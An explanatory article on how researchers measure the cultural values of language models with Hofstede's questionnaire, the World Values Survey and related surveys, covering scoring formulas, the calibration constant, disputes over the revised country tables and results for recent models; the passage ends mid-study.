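# Measuring cultural norms in language models with value surveys and survey-based dialogues

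## Culture, values, norms and the surveys that measure them

Researchers measure the cultural leanings of a language model by giving it questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people, then comparing its answers with those of national populations. They are interested in these comparisons because some ordinary requests have no single answer that is good everywhere. In *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks a chatbot for the best way to disagree with a boss in a meeting. They want the model to recommend a direct, factual debate to a Dutch user, but an indirect approach or waiting for a private moment to a Japanese user, to save face. If the conversation doesn't indicate the user's surroundings, the model should ask. Dev and colleagues, who work at Google Research, meant the example only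 as an illustration and did not survey Dutch or Japanese offices for it. Offices within each country also differ.

### Values, norms and appropriateness

The boss question involves three things that studies of language models often merge: what people value (such as respect for rank or frankness), what a group expects of an employee in a meeting, and whether a particular piece of advice fits those expectations.

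Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He distinguishes them from norms and attitudes, which usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. Under this definition, respect for authority is a value, while "Do not contradict the boss in front of clients" is a norm.

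A norm also depends on what people believe about each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes norms as resting on shared expectations about what people should or should not do in different types of social situations. Those expectations can differ from private opinion. In a 1972 study that the encyclopedia cites, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. A survey of their own views would have found complete tolerance, even though a landlord who acted on his guess about the others might still have turned a couple away.

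Appropriateness is the fit between an act and the situation. According to Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, it depends on culture and role and is often arbitrary. A remark can suit a comedy-writing assistant but not a customer-service agent in the same country. They argue that norms determine what is appropriate among strangers, while the history of the relationship matters more among friends and family. They call a behaviour normative when a widespread, conventional pattern of approval encourages it, or when disapproval discourages its opposite. They also distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, which people follow but cannot put into a single agreed wording. Implicit norms are therefore hard to measure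 by questionnaire, because questionnaire items have to be in words.

The results of a value survey are therefore not enough to determine what advice a user needs. Two societies could value respect for authority equally and still differ over whether a meeting is the right place to voice doubts. Dev and colleagues group values and norms together as part of what people think and know, separate from what people do. They also distinguish an answer's correctness from its appropriateness, which human raters usually have to judge. A reply that matches a reference answer almost word for word can still be inappropriate because of one misused honorific.

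### Hofstede's six dimensions

Much of the work on language models uses cultural dimensions developed by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. A cultural dimension is a scale on which researchers compare whole societies. The data came from IBM, which surveyed employees of its foreign subsidiaries between 1967 and 1973. Hofstede (2011), in *National Cultures, Organizational Cultures, and the Role of Management*, reports more than 100,000 questionnaires from 40 countries. Because the respondents had the same employer and were otherwise similar, nationality stood out as the difference between them, but the sample included nobody outside IBM.

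The model began with four dimensions and now has six. In the plain descriptions of Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture*, they are:

- **Power distance:** how far the less powerful members of institutions, including the family, accept and expect an unequal distribution of power.
- **Individualism** (against collectivism): how far people feel independent, as opposed to being parts of larger wholes. It does not mean egoism. In an individualistic society others expect a person to make their own choices, while in a collectivist one a person's place comes from the group.
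- **Masculinity** (against femininity): how far a society endorses toughness and open competition, and how sharply it divides emotional roles between men and women. The consultancy Hofstede Insights has since renamed this dimension "motivation towards achievement and success".
- **Uncertainty avoidance:** how much anxiety the unknown causes, and how strongly people want fixed habits and settled truths. Avoiding risk is a different thing.
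- **Long-term orientation** (against short-term): whether people see the world as changing, so that they must prepare for the future, or as essentially fixed, so that the past supplies a moral guide.
- **Indulgence** (against restraint): whether people consider it good to follow impulses and enjoy life, or regard life as hard and duty as its normal state.

Long-term orientation came from a survey of students in 23 countries, and indulgence from Michael Minkov's later analysis of World Values Survey data, so not all six dimensions rest on the IBM answers. In the boss example, Dev and colleagues associate the Dutch advice with low power distance and the Japanese advice with high power distance. In doing so, they turn a description of a society into a recommendation about one conversation.

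### How answers become a country score

A country score is a society's published position on a dimension. Researchers put the same questions to a sample of people in each country and calculate a national figure for each question, either the mean answer or the percentage of people who chose a certain option. They then group questions whose national figures rise and fall together across countries, and treat each group as one dimension. A fixed formula combines the group's figures into a single number, which Geert Hofstede placed on a scale from roughly 0 to 100. These numbers are meaningful only in comparison with other countries' scores. A power distance of 60 places a country above one with 40, but it does not mean that 60 percent of people accept hierarchy. Hofstede compares world maps of the scores to rough climate maps, with a good deal of variation inside each country.

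Hofstede, who trained as a psychologist, first tried to analyse the IBM answers person by person, and he recalls that they made much more sense once he compared country means. Two questions can be related differently across countries than within them, as an invented example shows. Three people in country A answer two questions with the pairs (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), and three people in country B answer with (3, 5), (4, 4) and (5, 3). The national means are (2, 2) and (4, 4), so the country with the higher mean on one question also has the higher mean on the other, and the two questions seem to belong to one dimension. Within each country, however, people who give a higher answer to the first question give a lower answer to the second. A dimension based on the national means would therefore order the countries correctly but misdescribe how people within each country differ.

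Sociologists use the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a group's characteristics apply to its individual members. For example, the Netherlands' low power-distance score does not show that a particular Dutch employee, or that employee's boss, enjoys open argument. The mistake is common, and Hofstede cites a review in which 100 of 180 studies using his framework had applied its national dimensions to individuals. Researchers also dispute how well the scores describe the countries themselves. Language models complicate matters further because a model is neither a society nor a member of one.

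### The World Values Survey and the cultural map

The other main source of human data is the World Values Survey, which has interviewed representative national samples in almost 120 societies since 1981. Unlike the IBM employees, its respondents come from the general population. Its face-to-face interviews include about 250 questions, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey*. The questions cover religion, family, work, politics, trust, tolerance of foreigners and well-being. Because the project publishes its data question by question, researchers can compare a model with a population on a single issue as well as on a summary scale.

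The European Values Study, a sister project of the World Values Survey, shares a common core of questions with it. The joint data for 2017 to 2022 cover more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study. The Integrated Values Surveys combine all of both projects' data since 1981 and contain 466 surveys from 118 countries or territories. The Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* reports that an eighth wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned until 2026. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* dates the start of that project's new round to December 2025. Until the new data are released, researchers are comparing new language models with answers people gave some years ago.

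The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of the questions to place each society on a cultural map with two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), measures how important religious doctrine is in a society. Traditional societies also tend to put more weight on deference to authority and on national pride. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. People towards the survival end prioritise economic and physical security, while those towards the self-expression end put more weight on individual autonomy, tolerance and trust, and plan their lives with less regard to obligations to kin. The World Values Survey reports that countries' positions relative to one another have changed remarkably little since the early 1980s, even though many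 populations have moved towards secular and self-expression values as prosperity and education have risen. The published versions of the map are hand-drawn and approximate, so a careful comparison requires the underlying data.

Two other instruments turn up in the literature. Schwartz identifies ten basic values, among them security, conformity, self-direction and benevolence, and arranges them in a circle on which neighbours express similar motives and opposites conflict; Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations. The 

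The GLOBE Project, a study of leadership and culture, surveyed more than 17,000 middle managers in 62 cultures on nine dimensions. It asked them separately how their society is and how it should be.

### From people to language models

The use of these surveys on language models began with systems that could not answer a question at all. What follows is history, since its numbers describe models from 2018 to 2020 and not present chatbots. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, studied three multilingual models, mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, whose training consisted largely of filling in missing words. They rewrote survey questions to match. The item about having enough time for personal or home life became a sentence with its last word missing, and they compared how strongly the model favoured each of two candidate words:

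score = log P("important") − log P("unimportant")

A model that assigns "important" three times the probability of "unimportant" scores log 3, or about 1.1. Arora and colleagues computed this score for Hofstede's 24 questions and 238 from the World Values Survey, all translated into 13 languages. They used each language to represent one country, such as Greek for Greece, Urdu for Pakistan and Korean for South Korea.

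The models' scores varied from language to language, but the variation did not follow the surveys. The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the countries in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. The correlations ran from −0.44 to 0.38 against Hofstede's dimensions and from −0.38 to 0.50 against the categories of the World Values Survey, and none was statistically significant. With only 13 countries, however, the comparison could have missed a moderate match, since correlations between models in the same study reached significance only at about 0.57. The models' rankings of the countries also differed from one another. Those of XLM and mBERT on masculinity correlated at −0.41, even though both models were trained on Wikipedia. Arora and colleagues suggest that one likely cause of the poor match with the surveys is that the people who edit Wikipedia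 in a language are a small and unrepresentative part of its speakers.

Chatbots can answer survey questions directly, so researchers no longer need to rewrite them as fill-in-the-blank sentences. In 2023 Yong Cao and colleagues gave ChatGPT Hofstede's questionnaire. Unlike with older models, researchers can also choose between recording a chatbot's default answer, with no country or culture mentioned, and telling it to answer as a person from a named country, which is called cultural prompting. The default answer helps show what users get when they say nothing about themselves, the situation in which Dev and colleagues warn against falling back on Western assumptions. Cultural prompting instead tests how well the model can imitate a population on request. A model might do this well and still give advice suited to a Dutch workplace to every user who doesn't mention their background.

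Researchers need to check either kind of answer for reliability and validity, as they do when surveying people. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. A model's power-distance score is unreliable if it changes when researchers ask again or reword a question without changing its meaning. A measure is valid if it measures what researchers claim it does, which reliability does not guarantee. For example, a model that chose the middle option for every question would have a perfectly reliable score, but researchers could not use it to learn how the model treats hierarchy.

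Hofstede argued that his dimensions were valid by relating them to facts outside the questionnaire. He counts more than 400 significant correlations for the first five dimensions, including those between power distance and income inequality and between individualism and national wealth. Because these correlations are about countries, they do not show that the scores are valid for a model that answers the same questions. A model's scores would have to be compared with its behaviour in other tasks, for instance by testing whether a higher power-distance score correlates with advice to raise a disagreement in private.

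## What country scores can and cannot be used for

Geert Hofstede wrote the Values Survey Module so that other researchers could repeat and extend his comparison of countries. The current version, VSM 2013, has 24 scored questions, four for each dimension. Academics may use it for free if they accept the copyright owner's conditions, listed in Geert Hofstede BV's *Research and VSM*. They must compare matched samples from two or more societies, and may not use the questionnaire to compare individuals, occupations or organisations. Anyone can calculate a personal score, but it won't reveal that person's culture, because personality and upbringing both shape the answers and one person's answers aren't enough to separate their effects.

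### Why samples have to match

In a 2013 article, Hofstede defined matched samples as similar in all measurable respects except nationality. At IBM he compared employees in the same seven occupational categories across countries. If he had surveyed engineers in one country and clerks in another, the difference between their mean scores would have combined the effects of country and job.

Hofstede's example of the mistake is "In for a surprise", a study by Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa. In 2006 they gave an Arabic translation of the questionnaire to 329 students from seven Arab societies at the University of Sharjah. They compared the results with the scores for the Arabic-speaking region, which came from 141 IBM employees surveyed around 1970, and the two sets of scores disagreed. Hofstede replied that he would have been surprised if they had agreed. He considered the comparison among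 the seven student groups more or less valid because those groups did match, and he pointed out that the Syrians scored highest on power distance and the Egyptians lowest. In his experience, studies of new populations don't reproduce his published scores, but they usually reproduce the differences between countries.

A language model fits these conditions badly. It has no nationality, and no age or occupation on which to match it with IBM's employees. Asking it the questions fifty times does not produce fifty respondents, because the answers vary through partly random word choice rather than through differences in upbringing, work and circumstances. A researcher who scores a model's default answers and then looks for the country with the nearest published score is repeating the Sharjah comparison.

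Cultural prompting comes closer to a matched design, because the researcher can keep the model and the questions constant, change only the name of the country, and compare the difference in scores with the published difference. For example, if two countries have published scores of 40 and 60, and the model scores 70 and 90 when it answers as a person from each, both scores are 30 points too high but the 20-point gap is correct. Hofstede expected replications to reproduce the gaps between countries. The scores themselves matter less, particularly because the scoring formulas contain a constant that researchers choose. Researchers can also compare the default answers of several models, as long as they don't read the result as a position among countries.

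### Testing the questionnaire on people

All this assumes that the questionnaire works on people, which there is reason to doubt. The published scores for individualism and power distance come mainly from the older IBM questions, many of which Hofstede and his colleagues later replaced. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, tested the current scales for individualism, power distance and indulgence on 22,863 people in 57 countries. They used the scales' twelve questions and scored them as the manual directs.

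They wanted to know whether the four questions on each scale measure the same thing. The usual statistic for this is Cronbach's alpha. For four standardised questions it is

α = 4r / (1 + 3r)

where r is the average correlation between pairs of questions, here calculated across countries. Alpha is 1 if the questions always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated on average. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.70, which takes an average correlation of about 0.37. Gerlach and Eriksson also correlated their country scores with the published ones. They treated a correlation above 0.60 as adequate and one below 0.40 as inadequate.

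| Scale | Alpha, all participants | Alpha, female students aged 18–28 | Correlation with published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.34 | 0.17 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

A negative alpha means that the average correlation is negative. By the formula above, an alpha of −0.71 corresponds to an r of about −0.12. Countries with a higher mean on one power-distance question tended slightly to have a lower mean on the others, so the answers partly cancelled out when added up. Forgetting to reverse a question worded in the opposite direction can make alpha negative, but Gerlach and Eriksson had reversed the questions that the manual says to reverse.

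The correlations with the published scores are also very weak. The highest is 0.28, for indulgence, which means that the two sets of scores share only about 8 percent of their variation. Some single questions did better than the scales they belong to. Agreement that an organisation should never give people two bosses correlated at 0.54 with published power distance, and it is the only one of the four power distance questions that resembles an original IBM item. The importance of having a boss one can respect correlated at −0.10. For individualism, the question about time for personal or home life, which Arora and colleagues turned into a fill-in-the-blank sentence, correlated at −0.20, slightly in the wrong direction.

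One objection is that 79 percent of the participants were students, and the whole sample had an average age of about 25. Many probably knew little about the jobs and bosses in the questions. Taras, Kirkman and Steel (2010), in *Examining the Impact of Culture's Consequences*, found that cultural values were more strongly related to outcomes among managers than among students, so a sample of employees might have given clearer results. But Gerlach and Eriksson also compared their samples with the World Values Survey on a different measure, autonomy values, and the country means correlated at 0.65 across 46 countries, so the samples did reflect real national differences. The young female students were closely matched, as Hofstede recommended, but their results were little better than those of the full sample.

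Hofstede had already answered a similar criticism. In 2001 Paul Spector and colleagues tested the 1994 version in 23 countries and found low alphas, some of them negative. Hofstede replied that the validity of the country scores was well established, so the scales had to be reliable, and that poorly matched samples might explain the result. Spector and Cooper then controlled for demographic differences and found no improvement. Hofstede's first point has some merit, because four questions can each capture a different part of a dimension and still add up to a useful score. But then the 2013 scores should have followed the published ones, and they didn't. He also warned that new samples reproduce the differences between countries but not the levels of their scores. That doesn't explain the mismatch, because a shift that affects all countries equally doesn't change a correlation.

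The published table has better support than the questionnaire. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2012), in *Improving national cultural indices using a longitudinal meta-analysis of Hofstede's dimensions*, combined 451 studies with over half a million participants from 49 countries and regions, and calculated separate scores for different periods. Gerlach and Eriksson summarise the results as showing that replications matched Hofstede's original scores fairly closely, but that the match weakened over time. It may have weakened because national cultures changed, or because many of the replications used other questionnaires. Studies that failed to reproduce Hofstede's pattern may also have been harder to publish, which would make the match look better than it is. Gerlach and Eriksson also compared their own results with the meta-analysis's scores for the 2000s. The correlation for individualism was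 higher, at 0.41, but the one for power distance was slightly lower, at 0.14.

The old table may therefore describe countries roughly even though the current questions fail to reproduce it. This affects how to interpret a model's failure to match the table. Arora and colleagues, for instance, needed a correlation of about 0.57 for significance, but the best human result in Gerlach and Eriksson's comparison with the published scores is 0.28. A model that perfectly imitated Gerlach and Eriksson's participants would probably have failed Arora and colleagues' test too.

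### Two tables under one name

Two versions of Hofstede's country scores are now online. On 16 October 2023 the consultancy The Culture Factor, formerly Hofstede Insights, replaced its scores for individualism and long-term orientation, while the Hofstede family's website kept the old ones. Both sites have the same scores for the other four dimensions.

The new individualism scores come from research led by Michael Minkov, a former collaborator of Hofstede's. Minkov, Dutt and colleagues (2017), in *A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension*, built an index from a survey of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries. *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) describes how much its questions differ from Hofstede's. Hofstede compared the importance of personal time, freedom and challenge at work with that of training, physical conditions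 and the use of one's skills. Minkov's survey asked about topics including obeying rules, arguing with people of one's own rank, religion, wanting to be a boss and arriving on time. For 47 more countries, Minkov and Anneli Kaasa used three World Values Survey questions on whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable. Old and new scores correlate at 0.75 across 58 countries, so the general order is similar, but a single country's position can change a lot.

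The revised long-term orientation scores are also based on a new index, called flexibility versus monumentalism. It contrasts cultures that prize adaptability and self-improvement with those that prize pride and a consistent self. According to *A Reconsideration of Hofstede's Fifth Dimension* (2018), it predicts countries' educational achievement better than the old measure. The table mixes sources here too, because the scores for the 47 added countries come from questions about whether children should learn thrift, obedience and religious faith.

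A country's score can depend heavily on which table is used. The United States scored 91 for individualism in the old table, the highest of any country, according to Simply Psychology's *Individualist Culture*. In the new table it scores 60, two points below Japan. The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* suggests two reasons: inequality has risen in the United States compared with countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden, and IBM's American respondents were mostly white, whereas the new sample followed the census. Neither reason covers the change in the questions, which could have lowered the score even if American society had stayed the same.

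The table below gives three invented models' distances from the United States on individualism. Nothing about the models changes between the last two columns.

| Model's individualism score | Distance from the US, old score (91) | Distance from the US, new score (60) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 30 |
| 75 | 16 | 15 |
| 65 | 26 | 5 |

With the old table, the model scoring 90 almost matches the United States and the one scoring 65 is far from it. With the new table, the model scoring 65 is the closer of the two to the United States, though it is slightly closer to Japan. Researchers often combine the dimensions into one distance by squaring the differences, adding them and taking the square root. If the model scoring 65 differs from the United States by 10 points on each of the other five dimensions, the change in the country's individualism score alone reduces the combined distance from about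 34 to 23. A finding that a model is "closest to the United States" may therefore depend on the year in which the researchers copied the table.

The two sides disagree about which table is right. Geert Hofstede BV's *Launching new Hofstede culture comparison tool* rejects the new individualism scores, arguing that they measure a different concept under the same name and that few observers would rate Japan as more individualistic than the United States. It objects less to the changes to long-term orientation, because the old scores for that dimension already came from the World Values Survey. The appeal to observers is weak for Japan, since Hofstede's own table placed the country slightly above the median for individualism, and Komisarof and Akaliyski list several independent measures on which Japan and the United States score close together. Komisarof, an American who has lived in Japan for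 27 years, finds Japan clearly more collectivist than the United States, while Akaliyski, who has worked with Minkov, does not.

Later data favour the revision, at least for individualism as these researchers define it. Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues built another index, covering 102 countries and territories, in *Individualism–collectivism*. Harris (2025), in *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes*, reports that Japan and the United States are 2.2 points apart on this index. By the same measure, Hofstede's individualism scores are 27 points too high for the English-speaking West and 22 points too low for East Asia. The study's *Online Supplementary Materials* show that the new index is more closely related than Hofstede's to all 28 outside indicators tested, including control of corruption (0.87 against 0.69) and national income per head (0.80 against 0.62). But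 most of these indicators describe prosperity, freedom and good government, so they are weaker evidence about how people behave at work, which was the subject of Hofstede's questions.

For now, a study of language models needs to name the table its scores came from and the date the researchers took them. Naming only the website is not enough, since The Culture Factor displayed an older version of the scores by mistake in the first week of March 2025. Some scores also don't come from surveys. Striped bars in the Hofstede site's charts mark "guesstimates" that fill certain gaps, so a model that doesn't match one of these has only failed to match a guess.

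### How much country explains

Even an accurate country score leaves out the differences among the people who live there. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, measured how much that matters. They took 50,116 respondents from 30 countries in the European Social Survey of 2023–24 and put 47 of its questions on values and opinions to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. Each model answered every question 20 times in English, and its most frequent answer counted. For each person and question they calculated

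alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

and then averaged over the questions that all the models had answered. If a person chose 2 on a five-point scale and the model chose 4, their alignment on that question was 1 − 2/5, or 0.6.

Wightman and colleagues then tried to predict each person's alignment from what they knew about that person. Country alone explained 7.3 percent of the variation for Mistral Large, 27.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15 and 22 percent for the other eight models. Fifteen social characteristics, including education, income, occupation and religion, together explained about as much as country or somewhat less. Country and social characteristics combined explained between 27.8 and 42.8 percent, depending on the model, so more than half of the variation between people remained unexplained for every model.

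Alignment rose with education, with a noticeable jump between people with master's degrees and those with doctorates. People who found it easiest to live on their household income scored 0.0385 higher than those who found it hardest. Religion made the largest difference of any social characteristic. Protestants scored highest, 0.051 above Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, who scored lowest. Wightman and colleagues think questions about gender equality and gay rights may account for some of this, since most of the models either supported equal rights or refused to answer.

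The gap between Sweden, the best-aligned country, and Bulgaria, the worst, was larger still, at 0.0896. This gap could have arisen because Swedes are richer or better educated on average, so Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents to give every country roughly the same social mix. The differences between countries hardly shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294. Country is therefore more than a stand-in for income and education, at least in Europe, and researchers have good reason to keep comparing countries. But they cannot assume that a model aligned with a country's average is aligned with its poorer or more religious citizens.

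The choice of questions mattered too. Country explained much less of the variation for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models on the 21 questions from Schwartz's value questionnaire, which describe a person in general terms and ask respondents how similar they are to that person. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the wider set, which includes questions on European unification and adoption by gay couples, may largely capture a country's political climate and media.

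Differences in alignment scores between groups of people are safer to rely on than the absolute scores. When Wightman and colleagues resampled the models' answers, the absolute scores moved noticeably, while the differences between groups stayed much the same. A high score can also partly reflect a tendency to choose the middle of the scale, because a middle answer is never very far from anyone's. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest average score (0.745), showed this tendency.

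### Choosing the human data

Hofstede's scores deal directly with work and hierarchy, and much earlier research uses them. They are suitable for testing whether a model's answers shift in the expected direction when the named country changes, especially on dimensions where the two tables agree, but they are a poor basis for deciding which country a model's default answers resemble. Gerlach and Eriksson advise against using VSM 2013 at all. They recommend other established instruments for individualism and power distance, and World Values Survey data for indulgence.

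The cultural map is a better choice for a default answer. Its data come from representative samples of adults, which Hofstede counted as matched, and researchers can score a model's answers to the same ten questions in the same way as people's answers. But the map reduces cultural differences to two axes, and the questions may mean different things in different places. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 study by José Alemán and Dwayne Woods, who warned that the World Values Survey's value scales are not properly comparable outside advanced post-industrial democracies.

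Raw survey answers require the fewest assumptions, since researchers don't have to suppose that four questions form a dimension. They also preserve disagreement within each country, so a researcher can compare a model separately with Bulgarians who left school early and Bulgarians with doctorates. A single country score or a point on the map would merge the two groups. The results still depend on which questions the researchers pick, as the contrast between Schwartz's questions and the wider set shows. Models may also have been trained on the World Values Survey's questions and published results, which is one reason Wightman and colleagues used the European Social Survey, although that largely limits them to Europe.

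## Giving a model Hofstede's questionnaire and computing its scores

Researchers keep giving Hofstede's VSM 2013 questionnaire to language models because it is short and free and has fixed scoring rules, although its scales have weak internal consistency in people. They ask the model the 24 questions repeatedly, average the answers and apply six formulas. James Luther and Donald Brown of the University of Virginia published two such studies in December 2025. They included their prompts, constants and scores, so others can check the calculations.

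### Asking the questions

Several questions are written for a respondent with a body, a job and a country. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) asks people about their health, how often they feel nervous and how proud they are of their citizenship. A chatbot may reply that it has no health or nationality, so researchers reword the questions. An early study of ChatGPT, *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies* (2023), stopped addressing the respondent as "you". Luther and Brown ask about "the average person" instead, both in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), which compares models with the United States and China, and in their six-country study, *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025). This gets an answer but changes what the question measures. A person reports their own pride, while the model estimates someone else's, and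 that person's country is unclear if the prompt doesn't name one.

The next step is to specify the answer format. Luther and Brown asked for a number from 1 to 5 and no reasons. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) asked for the number of the chosen option and a rationale in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Some models don't follow these instructions. Luther and Brown dropped Google's Gemini from the six-country study because it often gave unrelated responses.

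Researchers then choose a language and a persona. Geert Hofstede BV's *VSM 2013* has 23 translations, which volunteers supplied and the company publishes without quality control. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reported results in each country's own language, in English, in Chinese and averaged over all languages, to separate the effect of language from that of the named country. Luther and Brown set the persona in the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the question. They tell the model that it is an average person answering a survey, and for cultural prompting they add "from China" or another country.

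Finally, they repeat the whole questionnaire 20 times per condition in the two-country study and 50 times in the six-country study. They set the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, to its maximum so that the answers vary.

### From answers to scores

In the formulas below, m07 is the mean answer to question 7, and so on. Each dimension has its own constant C.

| Dimension | Formula |
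|---|---|
| Power distance (PDI) | 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C |
| Individualism (IDV) | 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C |
| Masculinity (MAS) | 35(m05 − m03) + 35(m08 − m10) + C |
| Uncertainty avoidance (UAI) | 40(m18 − m15) + 25(m21 − m24) + C |
| Long-term orientation (LTO) | 40(m13 − m14) + 25(m19 − m22) + C |
| Indulgence (IVR) | 35(m12 − m11) + 40(m17 − m16) + C |

Suppose a model's mean answers to the power distance questions are:

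- 2.0 on question 7, the importance of being consulted by one's boss;
- 1.5 on question 2, the importance of having a boss one can respect;
- 2.5 on question 20, how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss;
- 3.0 on question 23, whether organisations should avoid giving anyone two bosses.

Then

PDI = 35(2.0 − 1.5) + 25(2.5 − 3.0) + C = 17.5 − 12.5 + C = 5 + C

On question 7, an answer of 1 means "of utmost importance", so a higher number means that consultation matters less, and it raises the power distance score. If the mean on that question rises from 2.0 ("very important") to 3.0 ("of moderate importance"), the score rises by 35 points, to 40 + C. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) gives the published power distance scores as 80 for China and 40 for the United States, so a one-point change on this question equals most of the difference between the two countries. Many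 people in a human sample would have to answer differently to move the mean that far, whereas a model's mean moves by the same amount if it always answers 2 under one prompt and 3 under another.

Luther and Brown trace most of the differences on each dimension to one or two questions. Across all the models and personas in the six-country study, the mean answers to 10 of the 24 questions varied by less than 1.05 points.

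### The constant C

The constant C shifts every score on a dimension by the same amount. If two samples score 5 + C and 45 + C, they are 40 points apart whatever C is. But the distance between a sample and a published country score depends on C, and Asseri and Asseri (2026) point out in *Calibrated to Whom?* that nobody has published the constants behind Hofstede's country scores. The problem is serious when a study has only one profile (one set of six scores), because the researcher could choose six constants that place the model exactly on the United States, or six others that place it exactly on China.

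Luther and Brown chose each constant so that the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores in their study was 50. A model's score therefore depends on which other models they tested. In the two-country study, the lowest uncertainty avoidance score is 8.75, from GPT-4.1 in English without a named country, and the next lowest is 23.75. Without that one condition, the constant and every other uncertainty avoidance score would have been 7.5 points lower.

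The two studies also use different constants. For long-term orientation, C is 44 in the first and 31.5 in the second. In both studies, GPT-4.1's default answers in English come to exactly 0 before the constant is added, so its score equals the constant. That puts it 18 points above the published American score of 26 in the first study and 5.5 points above it in the second.

Centring the scores on 50 also brings models closer to some countries than to others. If a model scored 50 on all six dimensions, its differences from the United States would add up to 109 points and its differences from China to 159, because China's published scores are more extreme. Luther and Brown call a total of up to 90 points strong alignment and 90 to 120 soft alignment, so this model would be softly aligned with the United States. They also count Claude Opus 4 as softly aligned with the United States, though its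 total is slightly higher, at 114.

### Two ways to measure distance

Luther and Brown add up the absolute differences on the six dimensions. Other researchers, including Asseri and Asseri, use the Euclidean distance:

sum of differences = |d₁| + |d₂| + … + |d₆|

Euclidean distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆²)

The sum is 60 whether a model is off by 60 points on one dimension or by 10 points on each of six. The Euclidean distance is 60 in the first case and about 24 in the second, so it penalises a single large error more. The sum is easier to interpret, since dividing it by six gives the average error per dimension. Neither measure removes the effect of C.

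In the table below, both are applied to the four models that Luther and Brown found strongly aligned with the United States by default. Luther and Brown used the old country scores, in which the United States has 91 for individualism. The last column recalculates the sum with the revised score of 60 and changes nothing else.

| Default answers in English | Sum of differences from the US | Euclidean distance | Sum with US individualism at 60 |
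|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.5 | 35.3 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.25 | 42.2 | 107.25 |
| GPT-5 | 76.75 | 35.0 | 95.75 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 41.7 | 56.5 |

GPT-5 ranks third by the sum and first by the Euclidean distance, where it is only slightly ahead of DeepSeek-V3. The choice of country scores matters more. With the revised individualism score, GPT-4o goes from last to first and the other three models lose their strong alignment.

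### An early test with ranks

In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) avoided the constant by checking whether a model's scores put the United States, China and the Arab countries in the same order as the published scores. They asked each question with five random seeds and averaged the answers. They represented each region in one comparison by asking the questions in its language, and in the other by having the model answer in English as a person from that region. The results of their Cultural Alignment Test are now dated, since it covered Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

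The measure of agreement is Kendall's tau. Without ties, tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Three regions make three pairs, so tau can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1. GPT-4's average tau over the six dimensions was 0.11, both when language stood in for the region and with personas. GPT-3.5 averaged −0.06 with language and −0.39 with personas, and Llama 2 averaged −0.73 with personas.

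If a model ordered the regions at random, its average would have a standard deviation of about 0.26 around zero, assuming independent dimensions. GPT-4's 0.11 is therefore no evidence that it ordered the regions better than chance. Masoud and colleagues also concluded that GPT-4 did best on China, because it misplaced China on only a third of the dimensions but misplaced the United States and the Arab countries on all of them. But when only one of three regions is in its right place, the other two must have been swapped. Ties aside, GPT-4 swapped the United States and the Arab countries on four dimensions, which is weak evidence that it is especially accurate on China. Masoud and colleagues' masculinity formula also has 25 in the second term where the later papers have 35. If they used 25 in the calculation, some of the masculinity rankings could be wrong.

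### The United States and China in two languages

The two-country study covers GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model answered in English and in Simplified Chinese. In each language, it answered with no country named, as an average American, and as an average Chinese person. Each model completed 20 questionnaires in each of these six conditions, for a total of 17,280 answers across all models.

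When the prompt named no country, the models' distances from the United States totaled 654.75 in English (an average of 18 points per dimension) and 867.75 in Chinese (24 points). Their distances from China totaled 1,349.75 in English (37 points) and 1,145.25 in Chinese (32 points). Telling the models in English to answer as a Chinese person reduced the total distance from China to 947.75, which was a larger reduction than asking in Chinese produced. Combining the two methods gave a total distance of 1,059.

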